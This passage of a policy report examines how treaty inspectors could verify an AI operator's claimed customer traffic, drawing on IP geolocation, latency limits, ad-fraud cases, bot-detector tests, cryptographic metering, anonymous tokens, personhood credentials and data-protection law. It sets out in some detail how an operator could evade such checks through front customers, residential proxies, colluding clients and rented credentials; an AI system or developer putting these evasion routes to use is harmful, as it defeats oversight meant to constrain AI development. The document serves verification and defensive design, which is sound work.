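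Gateways have the records most directly comparable with an operator's logs, because they count tokens. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, a gateway that served over five million developers and offered more than 300 models. An inspector could ask such a gateway how many tokens it sent to one operator in March and compare the answer with the operator's log, allowing for gateways that substitute one model for another without disclosing it.

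For consumer services, the inspector could compare the operator's reported usage with trends in resolver queries, app downloads and panel visits. If the operator reported that free use had doubled in the month after an agreement took effect, but the other measures all stayed flat, the inspector would have reason to ask for an explanation. This comparison is helpful because free users leave no payment records. But the sources measure different things, and the differences between them would probably hide a 5 percent exaggeration. Some are also easy to inflate. The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020), an accreditation standard for companies that measure advertising audiences, warns that false app installs are common and easy to create.

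Business use is harder to count from outside. If a customer buys a model through Amazon's cloud and runs its own software there, its requests may never leave Amazon's network, so no internet provider, exchange point or panel would record them. McEachran puts the share of Anthropic's revenue that comes through cloud providers at 48 percent, which suggests how much business use these sources could miss.

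### Inferring the origin of a request

An inspector who has a sender's IP address can look up who controls it. Regional registries assign blocks of addresses to organizations and publish the assignments. Networks also announce to one another which blocks they carry, so anyone can check whether an address belongs to a home internet provider, a university or a cloud company. It would be a serious discrepancy if requests logged under the shipping firm's name came from a block that the operator owns.

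Commercial databases go further and estimate a location for each block. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them against 37,302 observations from measuring devices and schools with known coordinates in 175 countries. The median error was 3 to 16 kilometers on fixed networks but 179 to 207 kilometers on mobile networks, where one block can cover a large region. The share of estimates that were wrong by more than 100 kilometers was 9 to 20 percent in Europe, 53 to 61 percent in Asia and 66 to 72 percent in Africa.

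All four databases gave the wrong country less than 1 percent of the time. But Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared in more than one place, since these probably belonged to relays or shared connections. An inspector couldn't remove them so easily and should expect more errors. One database gives an accuracy radius with each estimate, but the true location fell outside it 51 percent of the time.

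Delay provides a physical check. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and a reply has to cover the distance twice, so:

maximum distance in kilometers ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a customer supposedly in Singapore answers a data center in Virginia within 4 milliseconds, its machine is at most 400 kilometers from the data center. A machine can seem farther away by delaying its reply, but it can't seem closer than it is, because the reply can't travel faster than light.

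*Overconfident Coordinates* (2026) combines location databases with these limits to correct the estimated positions of routers along internet paths. For one database, the median error fell from 207.1 kilometers to 5.4, and the share of paths within 200 kilometers of the truth rose from 49.2 to 91.2 percent. But people who run routers generally have no reason to disguise where the routers are, while an operator's front customer would have reason to disguise its location.

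### Relays and rented addresses

All these methods locate the machine that made the final connection, which can be far from the user for ordinary reasons. The shipping firm might route traffic from its offices in Rotterdam and Manila through one corporate gateway in London, so hundreds of employees share an address. A private user might connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which replaces the user's address with its own.

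Customers who run their software in a cloud create a bigger problem. The agent that repairs a retailer's website may run on a server rented from Amazon and send its requests from an Amazon address. The operator's researchers can rent a server there too, and their requests would come from the same block of addresses. Only Amazon knows who rents each server. An inspector could ask Amazon, but Amazon might name a front customer, and the inspector would again have to audit accounts.

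An operator that wanted its requests to look like private use could pay for a residential proxy, a service that sends traffic through devices in people's homes or on mobile networks. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) examines services such as Honeygain and PacketStream, which relay other people's traffic over their users' connections. Proxy companies have also recruited devices through unwanted Windows programs and phone apps with unclear consent notices. *Free Proxies Unmasked* (2024) cites research showing that bot owners like residential addresses because websites can't rely on an address's reputation to block the bots. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) reports that web-scraping bots increasingly use residential proxies to get past commercial defenses.

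A difference in network delays can sometimes reveal a proxy. The basic network connection runs only from the website to the proxy, while the encrypted session runs all the way to the real sender. If a round trip takes 20 milliseconds over the first and 150 over the second, something is probably relaying the traffic. The operator could shrink the gap by choosing a proxy close to its own machines. Finding a proxy also doesn't identify the sender, who could be a genuine user in a country where the service is unavailable.

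### How little bandwidth text needs

It would be difficult to send large amounts of research out to a relay and back if that took a lot of network capacity, but text takes very little. Suppose an operator disguises a million tokens per second, counting prompts and answers together, at about four bytes per token:

1,000,000 tokens × 4 bytes × 8 bits = 32,000,000 bits per second, or 32 megabits per second

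Many home internet connections could carry that much traffic, not counting overhead. If the service sent every token in its own 200-byte wrapper, the same million tokens a second would need 1.6 gigabits per second, which is still modest for a data center. The operator could avoid most of that overhead by requesting each answer in one piece. Even the 25 trillion tokens a day that Miller reports for OpenRouter would need only about 9 gigabits per second before overhead.

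A million tokens per second is 86.4 billion tokens a day, or about 346 gigabytes. Relaying them through a residential proxy at $5 per gigabyte would cost around $1,700 a day. At an average price of $1 per million tokens, the operator would bill its front customer $86,400 for the same requests, so the relay would add 2 percent, less than a typical card fee. Both prices are illustrative, but relaying would remain cheap even if they were several times too high or too low.

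A research agent would send its prompt over an encrypted connection to a rented server abroad. The server would submit the prompt under the front customer's API key, receive the answer and send it back. The content delivery network, the internet provider and a tap at the data center would all record a real request from a foreign address. If the agent ran in the data center, each prompt and answer would cross the data center's boundary twice, and an inspector might notice the matching flows. The operator could avoid this by running the agent's software in an office or a rented cloud, since only the model needs the data center's GPUs.

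A large volume of outside traffic is therefore weak evidence of outside demand. A small volume is somewhat more informative, because an operator can't have delivered answers to customers over links that carried almost no data. But the inspector has to allow for models that generate thousands of reasoning tokens and send the user only a short answer.

### Invented visitors in online advertising

Advertisers pay to have people see their ads, so a website can make money from fake visitors, and an industry has grown up to detect them. In the Methbot case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*, Aleksandr Zhukov rented more than 2,000 servers in commercial data centers between 2014 and 2016 and programmed them to load ads on blank pages. The servers imitated people by moving a simulated mouse, stopping videos midway and appearing to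 be signed in to Facebook.

Zhukov also leased more than 765,000 IP addresses to make the servers look like home computers. The U.S. Department of Justice said after his trial that he had registered addresses in the names of companies such as Comcast and Time Warner Cable. He also entered false locations in databases that the industry relied on, and he hijacked some addresses from their owners, according to The Record. Advertisers and others lost more than $7 million on billions of false views.

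An inspector who relied on registries and location databases could make the same mistake as those advertisers. A delay measurement would have helped with the servers in Amsterdam, because a computer in an American home can't answer a machine in Amsterdam within 2 milliseconds. It would have helped less with the servers in Dallas, which really were in the United States.

The Media Rating Council divides invalid traffic into a general kind, which companies can filter with lists of known bots and data-center addresses, and a sophisticated kind, which takes deeper analysis to detect. It also requires companies to report how often they had enough information to decide whether traffic was valid. If a company can judge 85 of 100 ad views, it must report the other 15 as unknown instead of assuming they are valid. An inspector of AI traffic should do the same with requests from relays and cloud servers.

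The standard also requires measurement companies to separate out internal activity, such as a website's tests of its own ads, which is the advertising equivalent of self-generated requests. But the Media Rating Council acknowledges that they can't do this unless the website provides a way to identify that activity. The rule was designed for websites that cooperate, so it would fail against an operator hiding its own requests.

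### Testing the detectors

Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FP-Inconsistent*, tested two commercial bot detectors on fake traffic they bought from 20 sellers. They gave each seller a different secret address for the test website, so every recorded visit had to come from a known seller's bots. Over three months in 2023 they received 507,080 requests. Each detector missed about half, although the companies advertised 99 and 99.5 percent accuracy. The miss rate varied widely by seller, with one detector missing under 3 percent of one seller's requests and 97 percent of another's.

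More than 82 percent of the requests came from networks on public block lists, which means many bots evaded detection without hiding where they came from. Lists of individual addresses covered only about 16 percent of the requests. Venugopalan and colleagues then looked for combinations of browser and device details that real machines don't have. Flagging these combinations reduced undetected bot traffic by 45 to 48 percent, but it also flagged about 3 percent of requests from real users.

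Venugopalan and colleagues consider a website owner who installs a bot detector to reassure advertisers while buying bots that can get past it. This setup resembles the problem with an AI operator more closely than most bot research does. A team that sets up false companies to test an account audit could also use their method to test the traffic checks, by sending its requests through relays it has bought.

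Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* (March 2025) examined visits by bots that crawl the web for research or security. It reported that a tool from Integral Ad Science, an accredited vendor, labeled 17 percent of visits by openly declared bots and 77 percent of visits by undeclared bots as valid human traffic.

Adalytics competes with vendors it examined. DoubleVerify, another company named in the report, called the findings inaccurate and misleading in its *Response to Adalytics’ March 28 GIVT Report*. According to Campaign Asia, DoubleVerify said that over 90 percent of the examples relied on a bot that doesn't identify itself as one, and that the company removes invalid views from the bill after the ad has run. DoubleVerify also sued Adalytics, and a federal judge has allowed its defamation and false advertising claims to proceed, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify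 Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*. MediaPost also reports that the Media Rating Council faulted Adalytics for overlooking the industry's practice of filtering out invalid views after ads run. Parties to an AI agreement would need to settle beforehand what counts as a missed detection, and at what stage.

### Where the comparison with advertising breaks down

Most advertising checks try to find out whether a visitor is a person, which is the wrong test for an AI service because much of its legitimate use is automated. An inspector who filtered out data-center addresses, as advertising companies often do, would discard requests from the retailer's website agent along with those from the operator's research agent. These checks also rely heavily on details such as fonts, screen size and mouse movements, which a program using an API doesn't have.

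In advertising, too, automation is becoming a less reliable sign of fraud. A HUMAN Security executive quoted in MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* said that about half the traffic the company observes is automated and about 2 percent comes from AI agents. Some businesses welcome the agents. PPC Land (2026) describes the founder of an online brand who wants more visits from AI assistants because they lead to sales several times as often as the average visit to his site.

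Ad fraud also has different economics. Each false ad view earns very little, so Zhukov needed billions of them, spread over hundreds of thousands of addresses. But an operator could run a large research project through a few business accounts on ordinary cloud servers, so a detector would have no crowd of fake visitors to find.

An AI inspector would also need a stricter threshold than the Media Rating Council, which generally treats errors as material once they reach 5 percent of reported activity. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has slowed down, research hidden in 5 percent of customer traffic would increase capabilities work by about an eighth.

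The advertising industry is still working out how to count AI agents. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists "human-involved" agent traffic as a gray area. The council expects to finish its new AI standards in early 2027. Those standards may help an inspector establish whether an agent is acting for a person, but the inspector would still have to find out whether that person works for the operator.

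## Could users prove their own existence to the inspector?

Payment, account and traffic records come from the operator or from companies it deals with. Users could hold some of the evidence themselves. Each genuine customer would have a secret that the operator lacks and would use it when sending a request. The operator could then prove how many customers it had by showing the inspector what they sent, which it couldn't fake for customers it had invented. In the 1990s, computer scientists worked out how to do this for websites that sold advertising.

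### Counting a website's visitors

Advertisers wanted a count of a site's visitors that the site couldn't inflate. Surveys gave useful figures only for the most popular sites, and a dishonest site could tamper with any monitoring software that an auditor installed on it.

*Auditable Metering with Lightweight Security* (Franklin and Malkhi, 1997) offers an early answer. In the journal version (Franklin and Malkhi, 1998), each visitor's computer does part of a long calculation and gives the site the result. To invent visits, a site would have to do the calculation itself, and the work would grow in proportion to the fraud. The method needs no outside agency and no check of who the visitors are. But an AI operator would have enough computing power to do the calculation easily, just as it could solve the puzzles in Douceur's proof.

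Naor and Pinkas, in *Secure and Efficient Metering* (1998), relied on secrets instead of effort. Their scheme uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and *k* points determine a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. It works as follows:

1. An audit agency picks a secret polynomial P(*x*, *y*) with random coefficients. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number *p*, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*.
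2. The agency gives each client a number *C* and sends it P(*C*, *y*), the polynomial with *C* in place of *x*. This happens only once.
3. When a client visits a site, it turns the site's name and the date into a number *y*, calculates P(*C*, *y*) and sends the site the result.
4. Once *k* different clients have visited, the site has *k* points on one curve. It works out the curve and finds its value at *x* = 0, which is the proof.
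5. The agency calculates P(0, *y*) from its own copy of the polynomial and compares.

For a small example, take *k* = 3, *p* = 17 and this polynomial:

P(*x*, *y*) = 5 + 3*x* + 2*x*² + *y*(4 + *x* + 6*x*²)

Suppose that *y* = 2 stands for the operator's service in March.

| Client | What the agency sends it | What it sends the operator in March |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 + 11*y* | 15 |
| 2 | 2 + 13*y* | 11 |
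| 3 | 15 + 10*y* | 1 |

For clients 1, 2 and 3, the curve's value at zero is three times the first number, minus three times the second, plus the third:

3 × 15 − 3 × 11 + 1 = 13

The agency puts *x* = 0 and *y* = 2 into its polynomial and also gets 5 + 2 × 4 = 13, so it accepts the proof. If only clients 1 and 2 had visited, the operator would know only that the answer was 12 plus an unknown number from 0 to 16, so all 17 answers would be equally likely. A real system would use a prime of about two billion, so a guess would almost certainly fail.

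The proof is a single number, however large *k* is, and the operator doesn't have to hand over its customer list. The agency enrolls clients without needing to know which sites they will visit. A client could spoil the proof by sending a wrong number, so Naor and Pinkas add a second value that lets the site check each number when it arrives.

### When clients work with the operator

A colluding client can give the operator its whole polynomial. The operator can then calculate that client's number for every month and needs one fewer genuine visitor each time. If 5,000 clients collude, an operator can prove 100,000 visitors with 95,000 genuine ones.

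The small polynomial above is a straight line in *y*, so an operator with proofs for two months could work out the proof for every later month. To prevent this, the agency chooses a polynomial of degree *d* − 1 in *y* and replaces it before too many periods pass. Naor and Pinkas prove that the scheme is secure as long as fewer than *k* clients collude and the number of colluding sites times the number of periods stays below *d*. A site with too few genuine visitors, even counting its colluding clients, then has at most a 1 in *p* chance of finding the proof.

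This requires little of clients. *Secure Accounting and Auditing on the Web*, by Naor and Pinkas, gives an example in which each client stores about 4 kilobytes. The system in that example checks for 100,000 visitors on each of 100 days and resists coalitions of up to ten sites.

Sites could also pay a fixed group of real people to visit, so Naor and Pinkas designed a test of visitor turnover. The agency picks a random number, and the site must produce a client's value that hashes to that number. A site that constantly gets new visitors will find one after about ten periods, while one that relies on the same group will take much longer. This test would work badly for an AI service, because genuine subscribers also return every day.

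The bigger problem is that the scheme counts users but doesn't measure how much computing they use. In the earlier example of ten million accounts, ten false ones used 5 percent of the computing. The operator could truthfully prove that it had the other 9,999,990 users without revealing anything about the ten.

### Signed receipts

Later tools can say more about each request or user:

| Tool | Who issues it | What it hides | What it proves |
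|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt | An authority certifies the customer's key | The text, if the receipt contains only a hash | The holder of the key accepted this request and its token count |
| Anonymous token | An issuer, after someone has checked the user or device | Which user received the token | Somebody passed the check |
| Personhood credential | A government or other body that gives each person only one | The person's name and activity on other services | The holder is a person who hasn't exceeded the limit on accounts |
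| Proof of a web session | The user makes it with the inspector's help | Everything on the page that the user doesn't reveal | A particular website sent this data |

A receipt uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Naor and Pinkas considered having clients sign a confirmation of every visit, but thought it too inefficient. Signing was slow on 1998 computers, and the agency would have had to check a signature for every visit. The agency would also have learned who visited which site.

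Speed matters much less for AI, since answering a request takes far more computing than signing a receipt. To reduce the checking, Naor and Pinkas suggested that the site combine its receipts into a hash tree, which commits it to the whole set with one short number. The agency then checks a random sample. The site also has to sort the receipts, or use a similar method, so that it can't count one twice.

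For an AI service, each receipt could contain the date, the number of tokens and a hash of the request and response. An inspector would pick a GPU-hour at random and ask for the receipts for that hour. The operator could then no longer claim that free users had used its false accounts' hours, because it would need those users' signatures.

However, most free users reach a chatbot through a website or app that the operator wrote. If that software controls the key, it can sign for work the user never requested. The key should therefore be in a browser or phone operating system made by another company. This is a problem for Google, which makes a chatbot, a browser and a phone operating system. Receipts also don't expose a front customer, because it will sign whatever the operator wants.

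### Anonymous tokens

Someone who plans a holiday with a free chatbot may not want to leave signed evidence of it. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) describes a system that lets users pass a check without identifying themselves to the website. The website asks for a token from an issuer it trusts. A separate party, the attester, checks something about the user, such as whether they have a valid account or an unmodified phone. The user's phone then sends the issuer a disguised request. The issuer signs it without seeing its contents, and the phone removes the disguise to get the token.

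The website checks the issuer's signature and that nobody has already used the token. It can't work out from the token which user received it, even with help from the issuer and attester. The user's network address or cookies could still identify them.

An operator could save the spent tokens and show them to the inspector. Their value as evidence would depend on who ran the checks. In the original deployment of Privacy Pass, one company ran the website and acted as both issuer and attester. An AI operator in that position could issue itself as many tokens as it liked. An outside issuer would be better, but a token doesn't show which attester approved it. If the issuer accepts approvals from several attesters and one of them cheats, all its tokens become suspect. A single user can also collect many tokens and could pass them to the operator.

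Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) reports that the company's systems already handle billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, mainly for services that hide users' addresses. But Cloudflare argues that websites should care less about whether a visitor is human, since they may want to admit some bots and block some humans. In June 2026, Cloudflare and the makers of several browsers announced an extension called Private Access Control Tokens. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* notes that they gave no date for deploying it. According to TechSpot (2026), the new tokens would help a website decide whether to welcome a visitor. That wouldn't show an inspector whether the visitor is a real external user, because an operator would welcome its own research agents.

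Anonymity also limits what an inspector can learn. The IETF draft standard *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) states that its method doesn't support auditing what bots do, because anonymous authentication is incompatible with controls that depend on knowing who is responsible. A token that hides a user's identity also hides whether the user works for the operator, which an inspector needs to know.

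### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that shows its holder is a person and reveals nothing else about them. An issuer checks, for example with a passport, that someone is real and hasn't already received a credential from it. The credential stays on the person's phone. When the person opens an account, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential and supplies a pseudonym for that service. The same credential always gives the same pseudonym on one service, so the service can refuse a second account. Other services get different pseudonyms, and nobody can link them, even with the issuer's help.

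Adler and colleagues cite British Columbia's Person Credential as an example. They also mention Worldcoin, a private project that scans people's irises. Some governments restricted its data collection but later lifted some of the restrictions.

These credentials could help with small free accounts, which are the hardest to audit. Suppose an operator wants to disguise a million tokens per second as free use, or 86.4 billion a day. The inspector accepts at most 100,000 tokens a day for each credential and treats any further use as unverified. The operator would need:

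86,400,000,000 / 100,000 = 864,000 credentials

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single one has too much power. If there were five and each person could get a credential from all of them, the operator would still need at least 172,800 people to cover the traffic. It could use its own researchers, since the credential doesn't reveal their employer, but a thousand of them with five credentials each could cover only about 0.6 percent.

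The operator could rent credentials from strangers. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people verify an account and then hand it to an AI system. To limit this, they suggest short expiry dates or regular checks that the original holder still has the credential. At an illustrative rent of $5 a month, 864,000 credentials would cost $4.3 million a month, compared with about $2.6 million for the tokens at $1 per million tokens. At a rent of 50 cents, the credentials would add only about a sixth to the cost of the tokens, but the operator would still have to recruit a huge number of people without any of them telling the inspector.

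### Proving what a website sent

An ordinary customer can't prove to an inspector what the operator's website showed them. A screenshot is easy to fake. A recording of the encrypted connection is also easy to fake, because the browser and the website share the keys that protect it, and the customer could use those keys to make a false page look authentic.

*DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) solves this by including the inspector when the browser and website set up their keys. The customer and inspector each hold part of the key that authenticates the data, so the customer can't forge a page alone. The inspector releases its part only after the customer commits to what it received. The customer can then reveal one line of the page, or prove a statement about the page without revealing any of it. DECO also checks where a line appeared, because a customer could otherwise present last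 year's total as this year's.

The website doesn't have to cooperate or know about the proof. In tests over a long-distance network, the connection and query took about 5 seconds, and proofs for three sample applications took another 3 to 13 seconds. In 2019, an older tool called TLSNotary worked only with outdated versions of the encryption protocol and didn't hide the data from the party checking it.

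The shipping firm could use DECO to prove that the operator's billing page showed 40,000 requests for March. If the log the operator gave the inspector showed 90,000, the operator would have to explain the difference. But DECO proves only that the data came from the operator's website, and assumes that the data is true. An operator can easily show a front customer a billing page that matches the log.

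DECO may be more useful on websites that the operator doesn't control. A customer could prove that its bank's website listed a payment to the operator. A free user could prove that a payroll company's website listed an employer other than the operator, without revealing the employer's name. This would be some evidence of independence, which the other anonymous tools don't provide. It wouldn't reveal second jobs or secret payments, and many genuine users have no online payroll record.

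### Inspectors who pose as customers

An inspector could also become a user. Its staff would open accounts under ordinary names, send requests at random times and keep exact records. Later they would look for those requests in the operator's log and among the hashes from the data center's network link. If a request were missing from the hashes, it might have traveled over a link that the inspector didn't know about.

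Test accounts can also expose inflated usage. If the operator exaggerated the usage of one account in twenty, 59 randomly placed test accounts would probably include at least one with exaggerated usage, as in the account audit. But if the operator could recognize the test accounts, it could record their usage correctly and falsify the rest. The inspector would therefore have to disguise them as carefully as an operator would disguise false customers, and the operator's fraud team might still ban some of them.

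The inspector could put an invented fact in some of the conversations and later ask the operator's new models about it. If a model reproduced the fact, that would be strong evidence that the operator had trained on the conversation. If none did, the inspector would learn little, because models don't memorize everything in their training data.

Test requests show that real requests appear in the log, but not that the other requests in the log are real. An operator could accurately record every genuine request, including all the inspector's, and also add a million fake ones.

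### Who gets a credential

Every tool that relies on credentials needs someone to decide who receives one. Adler and colleagues warn that an issuer could exploit weaknesses in its own system to create fraudulent credentials. A government could register people who don't exist. The privacy protections would then make the fraud harder to find, because the inspector couldn't trace a suspicious pseudonym back to a person. Comparing the number of credentials with the population wouldn't help much, because in a country with 200 million adults, 864,000 false credentials would raise the total by only 0.4 percent.

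If the inspector enrolled users instead, a rival state in that role could refuse to enroll genuine ones, making an honest operator's traffic look unverified. Naor and Pinkas assume that everyone trusts the audit agency to count correctly. In their scheme, anyone who knows the agency's secret polynomial can also produce a proof for visitors who never came.

*Metering Schemes for General Access Structures* (Masucci and Stinson, 2000) extends metering to visitors divided into groups. An inspector could use this to require a minimum number of visitors enrolled by each of several countries, so false identities from one government wouldn't be enough. But an honest operator whose customers nearly all live in one country couldn't meet that requirement.

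Personhood credentials also don't suit businesses, whose requests often come from software. Adler and colleagues suggest that a person could use a credential to vouch for an AI agent. An insurance company might then have one employee vouch for software that sends a million claims a day. A daily limit low enough to stop an operator from hiding research this way would leave most of the insurer's traffic unverified.

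Businesses usually have less need for anonymity, so they could identify themselves directly. Cloudflare reports that OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service already sign requests from their platforms so that websites can recognize them. A cloud company's signature might not identify its customer, so each business would need its own key. An inspector could certify that key after auditing the business's account and then require signed receipts. Certifying Anthropic's roughly 11,900 largest customers would cover about three-quarters of its revenue. The signatures would stop the operator from attributing its own work to those companies without their help, but the inspector would still need the audit to establish that the companies were independent.

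## What would the checks cost in privacy and trade secrets?

An inspector who audits accounts, traces payments or samples conversations learns things about people who never agreed to an inspection. In a treaty between rivals, the inspector may work for the government that some of those people fear most. The records also contain company and state secrets. How much the checks expose depends largely on whether the inspector sees the records directly or gets only a result from a sealed facility.

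### What a foreign inspector would learn

| Evidence | What it would reveal | Who has most to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Payment records | Customer list, prices, discounts and monthly spending | Operator |
| Account files | Names, home addresses, identity numbers, company owners | Users |
| Requests and responses | Medical and legal questions, business plans, private code, draft official papers | Users and business customers |
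| Network records | Where people connect from, and at what times | Users, especially dissidents |
| Tokens used by each account | Which firms and ministries rely on the model, and when their use rises | Business customers and the state |

An exile who runs a news site about her home country might use a chatbot to edit articles. An inspector from that country could identify and roughly locate her without reading her conversations, because her account file has her name and a location database can often place a home internet connection within a few kilometers. If the inspector wrote to her to confirm that she was a genuine user, she would also learn that her old government knew where she lived. Other users could be endangered by what they wrote, such as a question about an abortion or a same-sex partner in a country that punishes either.

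The operator's main worry is its competitors. A rival developer that knew what each customer paid could offer each one a slightly lower price. Customers' requests also contain their own secrets, such as a drug company's failed compounds or a law firm's draft merger agreement.

Government use can be sensitive even if nobody reads the text. An inspector who saw a defense ministry's traffic triple overnight could guess that something was about to happen.

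Research on verification has focused on the operator's secrets. Baker and colleagues define confidentiality as protecting sensitive information, especially models, data and code, from unauthorized access. They also warn that verification without adequate limits could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power. As one safeguard, they propose inspecting only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips used for months. This would spare small companies, but a popular chatbot runs on far more chips than that, so its users would still be affected.

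### Legal limits

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any operator that offers its service to people in the EU, wherever the operator is based. Article 5 limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, which favors sampling. If 300 examinations would expose a cheating operator, it is hard to argue that an inspector needs ten million names. Searching for accounts that share a payment card does require the whole list, but software could run the search on the operator's premises and release only the suspicious groups.

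The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU. Under Article 48, a foreign authority's order to hand over such data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement with the EU or a member state, although the operator may have another legal ground for the transfer. Article 49 allows some transfers for important reasons of public interest, but EU or member state law must recognize that interest. A treaty between only the United States and China would therefore not be enough to justify handing over a French user's data from an American chatbot. Sending the data to a neutral treaty body wouldn't avoid these restrictions, because the same chapter of the GDPR covers transfers to international organizations.

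European authorities have enforced these limits. In *Schrems II* in 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a data transfer arrangement with the United States, partly because US surveillance programs went beyond what was strictly necessary. In May 2025, Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data remotely. TikTok has challenged the decision. By the regulator's reasoning, even letting an inspector in Beijing view records on a screen would count as a data transfer. A sealed facility that released only a pass or fail result would be easier to defend legally.

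In China, an operator may need government approval before giving data to a foreign inspector. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval, and Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law does the same for personal information. It is unclear whether a treaty inspector would count as such a body. Article 38 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets personal data leave the country on terms set by a treaty that China has joined, so a treaty could provide a legal route for sharing that data.

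State secrets are harder to accommodate. China's State Secrets Law covers some economic and scientific information as well as defense and diplomacy, and a 2024 revision added protection for "work secrets", official matters below the level of a state secret. Under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, illegally giving state secrets to a foreign organization can bring a life sentence. An engineer in Beijing would want written permission before answering an inspector's questions about ministry traffic, so the party under suspicion would decide what evidence the inspector could see.

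In the United States, the Stored Communications Act bars companies that provide communication or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications, with exceptions such as consent. They may give other records, such as names and login times, to anyone except a "governmental entity", which the act defines as a federal, state or local body in the United States. So the act by itself would not stop an American operator from giving its customer list to a foreign inspector. Congress wrote the law in 1986, and how it applies to chatbots isn't settled. If the operator counts as the recipient of a prompt, it may be able to consent to disclosure on its own.

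A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts commercial deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to large sets of Americans' health, financial or location data. It exempts transactions that an international agreement requires or authorizes, so a treaty could allow access here too.

Legal privilege protects confidential communication between a client and a lawyer. The privilege generally belongs to the client, so an operator probably couldn't waive it by obeying an inspector. Under Rule 502(d) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge can order that disclosing documents in a lawsuit does not waive privilege in other American courts. Neither protection would bind a prosecutor in the inspector's country who had already read the advice.

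### The fight over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

A copyright lawsuit in New York has come closest to testing how outsiders could examine a large sample of chatbot traffic. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers followed. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles.

In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users chose to delete. OpenAI fought the order and later regained the right to delete chats. The publishers then asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The Decoder reports that OpenAI warned that a log often contains more than 5,000 words and may include addresses or passwords. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) adds that the 20 million conversations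 were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business, education and API customers.

OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. Wang rejected this and ordered the company to produce all 20 million. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026). He found three safeguards adequate: limiting the logs to a sample, removing identifying details, and a court order restricting who could see the logs. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose calls the government had wiretapped, because the users had "voluntarily submitted" their messages to OpenAI.

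OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* calls the demand an invasion of privacy and describes controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant chats. Removing names from chats doesn't remove all the private information. *OpenAI slams court order* quotes the company's example of a Washington Post reporter who used ChatGPT to help prepare an article. That chat could reveal the story even if it didn't identify the reporter. In a December filing, OpenAI (2025) objected to another order that gave the same logs to a separate group of plaintiffs.

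Redacting the logs to protect privacy then damaged them as evidence. According to the publishers' request for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI delivered the logs on December 15, 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang said this left the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a less redacted version on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say it still hid many of their own names and web addresses, which they needed to search for. An inspector of customer traffic would have the same problem, since a tool that removes every company name would also remove the shipping firm's.

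The publishers also complain that OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations in the agreed sample because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Whoever is right, the dispute shows why an inspector would want hashes of the records before choosing a sample, although hashes wouldn't recover deleted conversations.

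OpenAI lost the dispute over access, and the searches extended beyond the original sample. In March 2026 Wang ordered it to produce 88 million more logs and postponed a decision on sanctions (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In October OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). As of early November, the court had not ruled on the copyright claims (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

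The case is only a partial guide to treaty inspections. A single national court had power over both sides, could punish a leak and could order more evidence when the first delivery failed. A treaty inspector would have none of these powers. But the publishers needed a huge sample because they were looking for something that OpenAI's expert found about once in 800,000 conversations. An inspector looking for something that made up a tenth of customer traffic would need only hundreds or thousands of records.

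### Publishing totals instead of conversations

AI companies already study their users without having researchers read the conversations. In Anthropic's system, Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a model summarizes each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. The system drops groups that come from too few accounts, and another model removes descriptions that still seem private. In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy.

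Clio has also found coordinated accounts, including a group of automated ones that used Claude to write text to raise websites' search rankings. The individual requests looked harmless, but together they formed an obvious cluster. An inspector could look for disguised rollouts this way.

The minimum group size is a serious weakness, because ten false accounts that use 5 percent of the computing could fall below it. Inspectors could base the threshold on computing use instead of the number of accounts, but some published groups would then describe a single large customer. The operator also runs the whole system, so its totals are no more trustworthy than its other records unless the sealed facility repeats the analysis.

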